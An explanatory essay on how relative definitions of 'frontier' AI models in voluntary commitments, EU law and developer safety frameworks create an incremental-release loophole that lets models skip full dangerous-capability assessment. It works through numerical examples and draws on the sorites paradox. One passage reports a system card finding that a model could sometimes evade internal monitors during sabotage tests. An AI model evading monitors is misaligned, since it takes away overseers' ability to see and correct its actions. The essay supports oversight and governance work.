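# Relative definitions of "frontier" AI models and the incremental-release loophole

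## What depends on calling a model "frontier"

A frontier AI model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time. The term has no agreed technical definition. The companies that build these models have promised to test them for dangerous abilities before release and publish the results, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have imposed similar duties. Many of these promises and duties cover only some models, usually called "frontier" models. Whoever decides that a model is not a frontier model may therefore also be deciding that the promised tests and report are not required.

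### What developers promise in a safety framework

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing and safeguarding its most capable models. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed that December. The details differ between companies, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example to go through step by step.

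OpenAI tracks model abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. It chose these areas because they could lead to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In each area, the company has set two levels of danger. A model at the High level would significantly increase an existing risk, for example by giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical level would open a new route to severe harm, such as by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological agent.

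Before releasing any covered model, OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on it. To find out the most a determined attacker could get out of the model, the company uses its strongest settings and, where necessary, a special version that rarely refuses dangerous requests. The biological tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to the release of the agent. For each automated test, the company sets in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a danger level.

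The staff then compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The panel can conclude whether the model has crossed a danger level. It can also ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, which is slower work by human experts that may include laboratory studies or an assessment by outsiders. A model at the High level must have adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level must also have them during development. The panel makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which makes the decision. A full assessment is this whole sequence, from the dangerous-capability tests to the decision.

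The public sees it mostly through the system card, the safety and capability report that a developer publishes with a model. A system card can contain unwelcome news. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resists attempts to trick it into harmful answers better than its predecessor did. It also reports that Astra's written reasoning has become harder to monitor, and that the model could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. Outsiders would have struggled to discover these problems themselves.

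However, OpenAI's promise to publish applies only to frontier models. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the framework, the company pledged to publish its findings "with each frontier model release". In the same month, it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

Anthropic's promises have changed more over time. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptably low. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months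 that covers all its publicly deployed models together, in addition to its system cards. These policies are voluntary, and companies can change them. OpenAI was preparing another version of its own policy in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### The trigger and the danger threshold

Two easily confused conditions determine what happens to a new model under such a policy. The trigger determines whether a duty, such as testing or publishing a report, applies to the model. The danger threshold is the level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards before release or hold the model back.

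GPT-6 Astra is an example of a model reaching a danger threshold. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High for cybersecurity. It announced in *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, that Astra had reached Critical. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

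This finding placed new requirements on the company. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation of the model, encryption of its stored copies, monitoring of everything it does inside the company, and behavioural tests that it had to pass before staff could use it. OpenAI also paused non-compliant internal work with Astra until that work met the new rules.

None of this follows if the developer never tests the model. OpenAI's framework applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing safeguards report does not already address. Its examples are more specific, and include every frontier model that the company plans to release externally and incremental updates that show unexpectedly large gains in capability. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

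Any trigger of this kind is awkward because someone has to judge whether a model might be dangerous enough to need the full tests without having the results of those tests. The natural shortcut is to compare the new model with one the company has already tested. If the new model is hardly better, it is probably hardly more dangerous either.

A mistake in the trigger is also harder for outside experts to challenge than a mistake in the danger threshold. If a company sets its danger threshold too high, the test results still exist, and experts can object if the company has published them. But when the trigger misses a model, there are no results to object to. The loophole that concerns critics of relative definitions is in the trigger, so a better danger threshold would not close it.

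The two conditions can also change differently over time. OpenAI defines the High level in biology by how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, so that level stays fixed as models improve. The ordinary standard for "frontier" rises each time a better model appears.

One framework can set different triggers for different duties. Under Anthropic's policy, Risk Reports follow a regular schedule. Between reports, the company promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must obtain outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that matters to judging the risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an explanation of the policy by the AI governance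 research centre GovAI, describes that threshold as "a very high bar". Anthropic must also arrange a review, public or private, whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the policy, asks for one. Saying that a model "falls under" a framework therefore leaves unclear which duty applies.

### How developers make a model more capable

Developers can improve a model in several ways, and only some of them look like building a new one.

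Training a language model means adjusting its weights, a very large set of numbers. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A training run of 10^26 FLOP is one order of magnitude larger than a run of 10^25 FLOP.

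Better methods can substitute for more compute, so effective compute adjusts training compute for improvements in method. A model with K times the effective compute of a baseline performs as the baseline would if trained with K times the FLOP. In Anthropic's example, a developer who uses three times the compute and a method three times as efficient gets nine times the effective compute.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to make the model useful and well behaved, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In 2025 OpenAI said that progress with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, let it release better models more often than ever because new capabilities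 needed less training than before. A large gain in ability can therefore come without a large new training run.

Developers have even cheaper ways to produce a new release. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, usually more specialised set of examples. Distillation trains one model, typically a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger one. Quantization stores a model's weights with less numerical precision so that it runs on less hardware. OpenAI generally requires no additional safety measures for a model it makes in one of these ways from a parent model below the High level, unless there is reason to believe that the new model's capability has risen significantly.

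Some developers also publish a model's weights, making it an open-weight model. Anyone can then download it, run it privately and fine-tune it, even to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall it. An assessment of an open-weight model has to account for how other people might modify it.

Developers mostly compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. "Better than the best model so far" usually means higher scores on some selection of benchmarks, more training compute, or both. The selection matters because a model can lead on one benchmark and trail on another.

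### Why developers do not assess every release in full

The number of releases is one reasonable argument for limiting the scope of a framework. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, and by September 29 it had added appendices on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on an agent product that runs on Astra. Developers also make smaller changes to models already in service.

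A full assessment is slow. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reports that more than 100 outside testers, who between them spoke 45 languages, worked with successive versions of GPT-4o over several months before its release. The written analysis also takes effort. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the discussion of misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings alone fills more than sixty pages.

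Few experts can do these assessments. Suppose a company has enough of them for four full assessments a year and makes twenty releases. If it divided their time equally among all twenty, each release would get a fifth of the effort that a major model gets now, and most of the effort would go to models that barely differ from their predecessors.

Anthropic's original policy required new evaluations every three months. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished three days late, and says the delay gave its teams time to improve their methods and produced better evaluations. The company then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do, and doing it poorly can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic also conceded that some of its evaluations had left out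 basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best.

This account deserves some suspicion because a company is explaining why it should have to test less often. The mechanism is still believable, and a company gains little by inventing shortcomings in its own tests.

The argument supports limiting expert work. It is a much weaker reason to skip testing altogether, because automated tests are easy to repeat, and OpenAI says it built its own to keep up with a faster pace of releases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, describes an intermediate option. When OpenAI releases an updated model, it "may" run "light touch" evaluations to find out whether it needs more safeguards or a revised report, but it does not commit to running them. The company also considers a revised report unnecessary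 if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

Developers have to choose which releases to assess in full, and they often choose by comparison, calling a model "frontier" if it is clearly better than the best one so far. This works tolerably well when progress comes in leaps, but it can fail when progress comes in small steps. Suppose a developer assesses one model in full and then releases a slightly better one every month or two. Each release is only a little ahead of the last, so the developer can accurately say that it is not a frontier model and skip the full assessment. Through this incremental-release loophole, the newest model may eventually be far more capable than the last one assessed in full, and it may have passed a danger threshold without anyone checking.

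## What the relative definitions say

To apply a relative definition, someone must decide which model to compare against, how far the new model must lead, on which scale, and who makes the comparison and when. The comparison point may be the industry's best model, the developer's own best, or an older one. The scale matters because a model can lead in biology and trail in coding, and the timing matters because a model that leads at the end of training may have fallen behind by its release. Most published definitions are clear about the comparison point and vague about the rest.

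### Definitions that require a model to beat the best

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, voluntarily promised the US government that they would test new models for biological, cyber and other dangers, protect unreleased weights, and publish reports on what their models could do. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits the promises that mention particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier, and DALL-E 2 for images.

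The comparison point is therefore the best model that anyone has released. The companies stated no margin, so any overall lead would be enough. "Overall" implies a single scale, but the companies did not agree on how to combine a model's strengths and weaknesses into one result. They also did not name anyone to make the comparison.

The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the comparison point stays at GPT-4 and its contemporaries, so the promises cover almost every leading model since. If it means the day of each new release, the comparison point rises whenever a better model appears. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concluded that the promises cover only the next generation of models, which fits both readings.

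Within days, Tim Fist, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, pointed out in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the promises did not apply to a model only as capable as GPT-4. A company could therefore catch up with the leader and release its model without the promised tests. Even for models ahead of the frontier, the companies promised testing only for "major" public releases and reports only for "significant" ones, and they defined neither word.

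More companies joined in September 2023, and the comparison point changed. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a model is in scope if it is more powerful overall than the best model its own developer has produced. The change brings in new models from companies that trail the leaders, which could have improved their models for years under the July wording without any of these promises applying.

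The new wording also has a gap. In July the companies compared new models with "released" ones, whereas the September text refers to models the company has "produced". Read literally, the September text would allow a company with a strong unreleased model to release a slightly weaker one outside the scope, even if the public had never had access to anything as capable.

The same month as the first promises, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, defines frontier models as large, versatile ones that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Members had to develop and deploy models that met this definition. Taken literally, it excludes every model already in use, since such a model is itself an existing model and cannot exceed all of them. Also,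 on a single scale, at most one of the four founders could have had the best model at the time. The founders evidently meant something looser, such as "among the best".

The Forum has since adopted a looser definition. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, a frontier model now has to outperform "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", either on ordinary benchmarks or in tests of high-risk capabilities. The Forum says it wanted more organisations to be able to contribute. It could use a looser definition because having a frontier model qualifies a developer to join an industry body, whereas under the White House promises it brings work and publicity that a company might prefer to avoid.

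### Definitions that include a model that equals the best

In May 2024, sixteen companies made further commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea. By April 2025, the number of companies had reached twenty (Wilhelm, 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*). They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. The text, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), limits these commitments to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

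The difference between "exceed" and "match or exceed" matters most when several developers' models are about equally capable. Suppose three companies each release a model exactly as good as the best one available. A definition that requires a new model to exceed the best covers none of the three, while one that also counts matching covers all of them.

A reasonable argument for the narrower wording is that a new model may add little danger if an equally capable one is already on the market, because anyone who wants to misuse that ability can already do so. OpenAI accepts a limited form of this argument in its Preparedness Framework. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it announces the change, and that it remains more protective than the rival.

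However, the argument assumes that the two models are equally easy to misuse. A model that anyone can download is easier to misuse than an equally capable one that a company monitors. Paul Scharre, also of CNAS, noted that an uncensored version of Llama 2 appeared online a day after Meta released the open-weight model. A second model can therefore add a lot of danger without being more capable than the first, so "match or exceed" is the better wording for a safety duty.

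It is also harder to apply. Two models almost never get identical scores, so someone has to decide how small a gap still counts as a match, and the Seoul companies did not specify this. They also left out the word "overall", so it is unclear whether a model must match the best ones in general, in every ability, or in any single ability.

This ambiguity gives trailing companies a lot of leeway. A signatory with no model close to the best still had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. But the framework's risk assessments and thresholds did not have to apply to anything the company had released.

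### Choosing a scale and a judge in the European Union

The EU's AI Act uses almost the same words. Providers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities" have extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. Recital 111, which explains the purpose of these rules, defines the term as capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The word "recorded" suggests that only documented results count, so a secret model would not raise the threshold.

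European law differs from the voluntary promises mainly in who decides whether a model meets the condition. A developer must notify the Commission when its model does, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP does. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the notification may be due before training ends, and a developer who disputes the presumption has to disprove it. The Commission can also overrule a developer that wrongly decides its model doesn't meet the condition, by designating the model on its own initiative. It considers factors such as the number of users, the training data and the model's autonomy, and the developer may ask for a reassessment. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission alone enforces these duties, but only the EU's Court of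 Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) develop a scale for comparing models' capabilities in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, which was written for the Commission's research service but is not the Commission's official position. They collected the benchmark results of more than thirty models and used principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between the models. Their example uses four benchmarks, with each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1.

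A model's score is 3.27 times its result on GPQA-diamond (difficult science questions), plus 2.60 times its result on MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), plus 2.30 times its result on MATH-level-5 (mathematics), plus 1.98 times its result on HumanEval (short programming tasks), minus 5.25.

A regulator then chooses a reference model on the border of the category and uses its score as the threshold. With GPT-4o, which the researchers chose only as an illustration, the threshold is 0.99.

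The formula defines "overall" exactly, but a single score can hide a model's strengths and weaknesses. Ten extra percentage points on GPQA-diamond add about 0.33 to the score, and ten on HumanEval add about 0.20, so a model can make up for a weakness in one field with a strength in another. None of the four benchmarks measures whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, so a model could be unusually good at that and still remain below the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves warn that coding benchmarks are of no use for assessing biological capabilities.

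They recommend revising the benchmarks and the threshold every six months to keep up with the most advanced models. As the threshold rises, some models will drop out of the category even though they haven't changed and may be just as dangerous as before.

A developer might also score badly on purpose to avoid the extra duties. The researchers answer that low scores would damage its reputation, and that if the regulator gets a much better result with the same method, the regulator's result should count. The reputation argument is more convincing for a flagship model, which a company sells on its performance, than for a model sold mainly on price.

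### OpenAI's four kinds of covered deployment

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework combines relative wording with a rule of a different kind. Its general rule, which covers any deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold the company has not yet addressed, does not involve any comparison with the best model. OpenAI then gives four examples of what the rule covers:

- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company, such as its reasoning models o1 and o3;
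- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks with some independence) that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents that only its own staff use;
- any significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features, if the existing reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply;
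- incremental updates and distilled models whose capabilities have increased significantly and unexpectedly.

OpenAI does not define "frontier model" beyond its two examples. Elsewhere in the document, it describes the step from o1 to o3 as a "generational" improvement, which hints that only a new generation counts as a frontier model. If so, many releases between generations do not qualify. But OpenAI never states that rule, and a reader could just as well conclude that any model at the top of its range qualifies.

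The other examples use different comparison points. An agent has to advance "the capability frontier" substantially, which is a demanding margin, but it is unclear whether the frontier is OpenAI's own or the industry's. A change in deployment is compared with the reports the company has already written, so a model that is no more capable than before can come back into scope. This is sensible because people can easily modify an open-weight model.

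Read strictly, the word "unexpectedly" would exclude an incremental update whose large gain OpenAI had predicted. OpenAI probably did not intend this, and the general rule would still apply if the gain brought the model near a danger threshold. But OpenAI can discover an unexpected gain only by measuring the update, so the example can apply only if the company runs some tests on updates that it believes are out of scope.

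The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases largely out of public view. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decisions internally, and its employees can ask for a summary of test results and recommendations. It promises to publish information about "major deployments". A decision that a model is not covered could therefore remain unknown outside the company.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, did not change this scope. It applies to models that meet the legal definitions in California and the EU, while OpenAI notes that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds. The two documents can therefore cover different models. For example, a small model with alarming biological skills might fall only under the Preparedness Framework. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach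 to the most serious risks. The new version that eWeek reported in August could change the wording.

### Why the drafters chose relative wording

One advantage of relative wording is that it stays up to date as models improve. The companies intended the White House promises to last until comparable regulations came into force, and nobody knew when that would be. A benchmark score or compute figure chosen in 2023 might soon have gone out of date. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act addresses the same problem by calling for regular adjustments to the Act's compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

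A relative definition also spares small developers by limiting the duties to a short list of companies, which can usually afford them. Fist estimated that the seven companies that made promises at the White House included most of those with the expertise and supercomputers to build the most capable models. He thought it would be nearly impossible to get similar promises from everyone who makes narrower systems, because there are far too many developers.

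Another reason for using relative definitions in 2023 was that nobody had an agreed way to measure dangerous capabilities. The White House document calls the evaluation of safety and capabilities "an open area of scientific inquiry". Companies could agree to be careful with future models without first settling on a numerical threshold. This also meant that they did not have to test models they were already selling.

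These are good reasons to start with a relative definition, but weaker reasons to keep one for years. A relative definition ranks models against each other, but the danger depends on what a model can do. Rank is a fairly good guide to danger as long as only the very best models are dangerous. Once several generations of models are dangerous, a small developer can release a model that would have caused alarm two years earlier, and a definition based only on the current best models will not cover it.

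### One invented model under every definition

Suppose a company is about to release a model, M. On some agreed set of tests, the best existing model, which belongs to a rival, scores 80 overall, 90 in coding and 60 in biology. M scores 78 overall, 90 in coding and 70 in biology. The company's own previous best scored 74 overall, and no model that has been in wide use for at least a year scores above 70 overall. For OpenAI's framework, suppose the company is OpenAI.

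| Definition | Is M in scope? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | No | 78 is below 80, and the word "overall" excludes the lead in biology. |
| White House, September 2023 | Yes | 78 is above the company's previous best of 74. |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 (Google) | Unclear | Yes if a lead in one field is enough; no if the lead must be general. |
| Frontier Model Forum, current | Yes | 78 is above the 70 of the year-old models. |
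| Seoul commitments (AGORA) | Unclear | Yes if coding and biology are enough, or if 78 counts as matching 80. |
| EU AI Act (European Commission) | Unclear | Yes if the Commission counts models scoring 78 among the "most advanced". |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Depends on biology | Yes if M might reach the High level and no existing safeguards report addresses the risk. |

The July 2023 wording does not take into account M's most worrying feature, its lead in biology. OpenAI's general rule handles this best because it is based on how close M is to a danger threshold rather than how M ranks. Even under that rule, the company has to suspect the problem before it has run the full tests.

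Whether M is in scope also depends on facts that have nothing to do with M. If the company itself had made the model that scores 80, M would be out of scope under the September 2023 wording. This situation is common, because developers often sell a cheaper model alongside their best one. If the rival released a model that scores 90 overall, 95 in coding and 75 in biology a week before M came out, M would no longer match the best model in anything, so it would fall outside the Seoul definition on any ordinary reading.

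## How every release in a series can fall outside the definition

Small steps alone do not create the loophole. Suppose there is one agreed scale of capability, and a rule requires a full assessment of any model that exceeds the best existing one. A developer whose new model is one point better than the best must assess it, and if its next model is another point better, it must assess that one too. A model can avoid assessment only by being no better than some existing model, and the best existing model had to be assessed when it set the record, unless it was available before the rule began.

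The White House promises of July 2023 came close to this rule, since the companies stated no margin. The loophole needs at least one of four further conditions:

- a margin, so that a new model must be some distance ahead before the rule applies;
- a comparison point that is already ahead of the new model, such as an unreleased model, a stronger model in the same product line or a rival's model;
- several scales, so that the developer can choose one on which the new model does not lead;
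- a vague word, such as "significantly", in place of a stated margin.

A carefully written policy is more likely to include a margin than any other condition, because a margin lets experts spend their time on the models that differ most.

### A margin and a moving comparison

Imagine a trigger that requires a full assessment when a model has at least four times the effective compute of its comparison point. Anthropic used that figure in its 2025 policy, with an anchored comparison. A developer has just assessed a model in full, and each later release has 1.9 times the effective compute of the one before. The developer might argue as follows:

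1. Only a release with at least four times the effective compute needs a full assessment.
2. Each release has only 1.9 times the effective compute of the one before.
3. Therefore, no release needs a full assessment.

It is unclear from the first premise which earlier model a release must have four times the effective compute of. If it is the previous release, the conclusion follows for every future release, as long as each has less than four times the effective compute of the one before. The conclusion does not follow if it is the last fully assessed model, because the second premise only compares consecutive releases.

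To reach the same conclusion under an anchored comparison, the developer would need the false premise that if B is not notably better than A, and C is not notably better than B, then C is not notably better than A. Two steps of 1.9 multiply to 3.6, which is still below the margin, but three steps multiply to 6.9. "Not notably better" is therefore not transitive, meaning that it does not always carry over from one pair to the next. "Notably better" is transitive here, since a model with four times the effective compute of a second model, which itself has four times that of a third, has sixteen times the effective compute of the third.

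The same pattern occurs in the theory of choice. Economists generally assumed that someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must be indifferent between A and C. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped that assumption and built a theory around "just noticeable differences", the smallest differences a person can detect. For example, nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, but enough extra grains add up to a spoonful, which anyone can taste. The margin in a trigger plays the same role as a just noticeable difference, except that somebody has chosen it and written it down.

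The table covers six releases by the developer, starting from the fully assessed model, whose effective compute is set to 1. The fixed threshold is 40 times that amount.

| Release | Effective compute | Moving comparison (previous release) | Anchored comparison (last fully assessed model) | Fixed threshold (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.9x: no | 1.9x: no | No |
| 2 | 3.6 | 1.9x: no | 3.6x: no | No |
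| 3 | 6.9 | 1.9x: no | 6.9x: full assessment | No |
| 4 | 13.0 | 1.9x: no | 1.9x: no | No |
| 5 | 24.8 | 1.9x: no | 3.6x: no | No |
| 6 | 47.0 | 1.9x: no | 6.9x: full assessment | Full assessment |

Under the moving comparison, the developer never has to do another full assessment, although its sixth release has 47 times the effective compute of the last model it assessed. Under the anchored comparison, it must fully assess the third and sixth releases, and no other release has more than 3.6 times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model. Under the fixed threshold, the developer can release a model with an effective compute of 24.8 without an assessment, but must assess the sixth release and every later one that stays above 40.

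These results don't depend much on the step size of 1.9. Under a moving comparison, any step below four escapes assessment, so six releases could in principle take a developer almost 4,096 times (four to the sixth power) beyond its last assessment. Under an anchored comparison, smaller steps only delay the assessment. With steps of 1.3, the developer would reach the margin at the sixth release instead of the third, and the unassessed gap would still never reach four.

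Such a series is plausible. Anthropic illustrates what it means by faster progress with a baseline in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that pace, a developer would gain a factor of 1.9 in about three and a half months and complete the series in about 21 months. Anthropic counts 81-fold growth in a year as double the pace, which would shorten the series to between ten and eleven months.

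Because the comparison moves with each release, whether a developer has to assess its models can depend entirely on its release schedule. With ninefold progress a year, a developer that released one model annually would have to assess every one, because each would be nine times ahead of the last. A developer with the same progress that released a model every three and a half months would never have to assess any. A developer need not intend this, since it may release often because its customers want improvements sooner.

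### The sorites paradox

Philosophers have studied arguments like this for more than two thousand years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the first version is usually credited to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, and the name "sorites" comes from the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two don't; if two don't, three don't; and so on, until it follows that a million grains don't.

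The entry gives three conditions for such a paradox: the cases can be ordered along some dimension, neighbouring cases differ only slightly, and the word applies to the first case but not to the last. A series of small releases meets all three for the phrase "adequately covered by the last full assessment". The releases can be ordered by effective compute, the steps are small, and the phrase is true of the model that the developer has just assessed but false of one with 47 times the effective compute.

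Most philosophers who write about the paradox reject one of its premises. Supporters of the epistemic theory believe a heap begins at an exact number of grains, although nobody can find out what it is. Supervaluationists, who think a vague word can acceptably be made precise in many ways, hold that some step in the argument must fail even though no particular step is false. On both views, the claim that a single grain never makes the difference is false.

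Comparing each release only with the one before it turns this untrue premise into a rule. Under the rule, a new release needs no new assessment if the last one needed none and the new one is only slightly better. Somebody could refute the premise as a claim about the models, but a developer that follows the rule through the sixth release has still kept its word, because the rule is what it promised to follow.

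On the epistemic theory, nobody can discover where a heap begins. But a developer that has set test scores for its danger thresholds can find out which release first reaches them, within the limits of its tests, by testing every release. A definition that compares each release with a moving baseline can exempt every release from this testing.

The encyclopedia entry also describes a "forced march" version of the paradox, in which a speaker has to judge each case in turn. A speaker who has said that one number of grains is not a heap feels bound to say the same of the next number. A safety panel that considers releases one at a time is in a similar position. If it decided in March that a 1.9-fold improvement did not need a full assessment, a colleague can reasonably ask in July why another 1.9-fold improvement needs one.

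The philosopher Dorothy Edgington, whom the entry quotes, describes a related "mañana paradox," in which an unwelcome task needs doing but it never matters whether someone does it today or tomorrow. A developer can put off a full assessment in the same way. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the company considers a revised report unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A developer whose next model is always a few weeks away could rely on this exception every time, unless the next model gets its own report.

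### Comparison points that are already ahead

A developer can avoid a rule that covers any model better than the current best, even with no margin, if the current best is a model it has not released. For example, a company that always keeps a stronger model for its own staff might release a model at level 8 when it has one at level 10 internally, then one at 16 when it has one at 20, and then one at 32 when it has one at 40. The released models become four times as capable between the first and third releases, but none of them exceeds the company's own best model.

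The September 2023 wording of the White House commitments compared a new model with the best its developer had "produced". Under that wording, a company could keep its strongest models unreleased and release only weaker ones, none of which would meet the definition. The commitment to test before a major public release would not cover the stronger models either, because the company never releases them.

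Anthropic's current policy handles this case better. For the separate analyses it promises between Risk Reports, Anthropic compares a new public model only with models whose risks it has analysed in public, so a secret model cannot raise the comparison point. It also promises to publish an analysis if an internal model could pose risks of sabotage or automated AI research significantly beyond those it has already analysed. It has 30 days from reaching that conclusion, which may be some time after staff start using the model.

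Excluding a model because its developer has a stronger one is a problem mainly when the stronger one was not assessed. If a developer has fully assessed its flagship, that assessment probably covers a cheaper model that is weaker in everything, unless the developer offers the cheaper model in a riskier way, for example by publishing its weights. But if the flagship was out of scope because its improvement fell short of the required margin, the cheaper model is also out of scope because it is behind the flagship, and the developer assesses neither.

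#### Two developers that leapfrog each other

When the comparison point is the industry's best model, a rival's release can raise it. Suppose two companies take turns releasing the best model, and each new model has 2.2 times the effective compute of the other company's latest one. With a margin of four, neither company has to do a full assessment. But each new model has 4.8 times the effective compute of the same company's previous one, so comparing it with that company's own best would bring every release into scope.

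More competitors make this worse. With two companies taking turns, each can release a model almost 16 times beyond its own last one without reaching the margin, and with three companies the limit is almost 64 times. The industry can also move arbitrarily far beyond the last model that anyone assessed. This example depends on the margin, because under the strict rule every new leader would be in scope.

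Counting models that have not yet been released can make the problem worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a company's baseline for judging extra risk might or might not include its competitors' models, or even models it expects them to release. If companies counted expected models, each could act recklessly partly because it expected the others to. An assessment trigger that compared a new model with a rival's forthcoming one would have the same weakness, since a developer could avoid the assessment because of a rumour.

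#### A follower that is never in scope

A company that stays behind the leaders can remain outside a strict industry-wide definition forever. Suppose the leader fully assesses a new model, finds that it would help a novice make a biological weapon, and adds safeguards before releasing it. A year later, a follower builds an equally capable model. By then the leader has a better one, so the follower's model does not exceed the industry's best, and the follower has no duty to test it or add safeguards, even if it plans to publish the weights.

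The delay may be shorter than a year. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* says open-weight models need "only a few months" to catch up with closed systems. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a follower three months behind has a little over half as much as the leader. That is close enough for the follower to be dangerous whenever the leader is, but a rule that covers only models that exceed the best existing one would still exclude it.

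This result might be defensible if the follower's model adds little risk because the leader's is already available. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examine the same reasoning where companies use it to justify weaker safeguards. They argue that for misuse it holds only if criminals know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. They consider the last condition unlikely because different models have different strengths.

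The defence is even weaker in the follower's case, because the follower may lack the leader's safeguards. The defence also fails for the risk that a model escapes human control. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing such an event; a second similar model could double that probability.

### Several scales and vague words

A developer that may choose the scale can also avoid a strict rule, even when its models improve in everything. Suppose a definition applies only to models that beat the previous best on a test of the developer's choice, and that a model starts with 50 points each in coding, biology and mathematics. The next three releases score as follows:

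| Release | Coding | Biology | Mathematics | Test on which it trails the previous release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50 | |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 49 | Mathematics |
| 2 | 70 | 59 | 59 | Biology |
| 3 | 69 | 69 | 69 | Coding |

Each release scores one point lower than its predecessor on one of the three tests, a different one each time, and ten points higher on the other two. For each release, the developer can therefore point to a test on which it does not lead, even though the third release scores 19 points higher than the starting model on every test. If the rule had specified in advance that models would be compared by their average score on the three tests, every release would have been in scope.

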